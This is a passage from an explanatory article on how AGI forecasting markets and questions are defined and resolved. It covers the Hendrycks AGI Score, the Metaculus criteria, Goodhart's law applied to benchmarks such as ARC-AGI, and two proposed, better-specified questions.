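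The market accepts a score from the people who wrote the definition, or from a third party who grades in a comparable way, if it appears within six months of the model's release. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give different estimates for the same system. That is reasonable for research, but it means a market's creator may have to choose between graders after money is at stake. Khoja's forecast has a related weakness, since people who co-wrote the definition could end up grading the forecast.

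Under the six-month rule, the market would also treat a model that deserved 96% as a failure if nobody graded it within six months of its release. Nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for any 2026 model.

Only seven people had traded on a companion Manifold question, *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* Before that release, it gave a 54% chance that a credible organization would judge some AI system able to sustain itself, and a 24% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI as defined in its agreement with Microsoft.

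### Metaculus's long-running question

The best-known AGI forecast comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which about 1,900 people have answered. The question requires one unified system to meet four criteria. Manifold's question of the same name copies these criteria in full.

| Criterion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert questioning fails to reveal the machine, with text, images and audio | Someone has to organize a test that Metaculus considers well designed |
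| Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions | Probably the last to fall |
| Average at least 90% on a large set of questions from many academic subjects (MMLU) | Leading models passed this level in 2024 |
| Solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS test on the first try | Probably within reach, but companies rarely report APPS scores |

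The Metaculus question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts. The developers' statement is the easiest of these to abuse, because a company's confident press release could be accepted as credible.

The estimated date moved earlier by more than three years in just over a year. In October 2025 it was June 2033, with a displayed range of 2028 to 2045. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded September 2032 in March 2026, and by late November the estimate was April 15, 2030. The criteria may also have changed. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every academic subject in addition to a 90% average, while the page Longterm Wiki saved lists only the average. A model that averaged 92% but scored 70% in one subject would pass under the saved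 wording and fail under Manifold's.

Critics complain that the criteria are both too weak and too strong. The academic and programming tests are narrow tasks that involve no learning, so a system could pass them without being general. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that it is, though only seven people took part and the market's creator alone decides the outcome. But a system that could do every desk job would not count if it couldn't assemble a model car. The Turing test is also flawed because a judge may be able to identify a commercial chatbot by asking it to break its company's rules.

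Requiring all four criteria also means that the date is when the last one is met. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met by 2030, the chance of meeting all four by then would be 41% (0.8⁴). The criteria are not actually independent, but the forecast still depends largely on robot hands and on whether somebody will run the Turing test.

Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), an easier question on the same site, had an estimate of October 2027 when the harder one stood at 2033. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick counted three of the easier question's four tests as passed by February 2026. GPT-3 had passed a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, GPT-4 the SAT, and GPT-4.5 a weak Turing test. Only the test on a classic Atari game remained.

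Kalshi and Polymarket avoided the need to measure intelligence by offering bets on whether OpenAI would announce that it had developed AGI. The Information reported odds of 11% to 15% that it would do so in the following year. An announcement is easy to observe, but the company decides when to make one. When Greg Brockman spoke of the start of an AGI era in September 2026, whether that counted depended on how the rules defined "announce".

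### What happens once a test matters

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems have some ability, and a new test passes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Then 18 capable systems and 4 others pass, so a system that passes has an 82% chance of having the ability. Once companies train for the test, perhaps 60% of the systems without the ability, or 48 of them, pass too, and the chance that a passing system has the ability drops to 27%.

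The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for ARC-AGI. But Gemini's familiarity with ARC's color scheme is strong evidence that ARC material gets into models' training data.

A system can also reach the maximum score on a test without the event that the score was expected to mark. Anyone who used 85% on ARC-AGI-3 as a stand-in for AGI in March 2026 could have won a bet within six months on the basis of the adapter score, even though the test's makers denied that it was AGI. When developers lose interest in an old test, as they did with APPS, nobody produces the score that would settle the question.

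Forecasters can make the opposite mistake and trust a test's difficulty too much. In February 2026 an automated trader on Manifold gave a 90% score on ARC-AGI-2 by April less than a 5% chance, arguing that the test's makers had designed it so that scale alone would not be enough. It was still using 54% as the best score, although Gemini 3 Deep Think had already reached 84.6%. The trader raised its estimate to about 40% after others corrected it.

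### Two better questions

For the ARC tests, a question could read:

> Before July 1, 2027 (UTC), will ARC Prize publish a score of at least 95% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 for any model run with its standard harness?

- Any cost and any reasoning effort is allowed. Adapter scores and contest entries do not count.
- If ARC Prize changes the games, scoring or harness, new scores count only if the change moves the scores already listed by less than one point. Otherwise the question closes without a result.
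- A score that ARC Prize withdraws within 30 days does not count.
- Three people, named when the question opens, settle anything else by majority vote.

The best standard score in early December 2026 was 81.2%, so a 95% threshold leaves the outcome uncertain. The one-point tolerance would have absorbed the scoring change of April 2026. But the question would miss most of what people want to know about AGI. A yes would show that a model can learn small, rule-bound games while relying on its own notes, and several models can already learn them when they keep their reasoning. ARC-AGI-4 would make a better target, particularly if the question covered only the first 90 days after launch, when companies have had little time to train for it. Nobody can write that question properly until ARC Prize publishes the scoring rules.

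For the tests based on human abilities:

> Before January 1, 2029 (UTC), will a panel of three graders give a publicly available AI system an AGI Score of at least 95%?

- The question names the graders when it opens. None may work for an AI company or be an author of the definition.
- Each grader scores the system separately, using the October 2025 task list and unpublished questions. The middle of the three totals counts.
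- Every December, the panel grades the top three models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- Notes that the system saves by itself count as memory. Internet search does not.
- The panel also grades 20 university graduates and publishes their scores.

If the graders gave 93%, 96% and 97%, the question would resolve yes, whereas with a single grader it could resolve either way. Yearly grading keeps the question from being decided by a lack of published scores, and the date allows a direct comparison with Khoja's 50%. The 95% threshold also rules out a system that entirely lacks one of the ten abilities.

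The panel would be expensive, and its members would still have to judge whether a system can do a task. The longest delay in the memory tasks is usually 48 hours, so a yes resolution would not show that a system can learn a job over several months. The score also doesn't measure physical work or cost. The graduates' scores might show that 95% is the wrong threshold for human-level performance. If they averaged 75%, a system scoring 90% would beat the average graduate, but the question would still resolve no.
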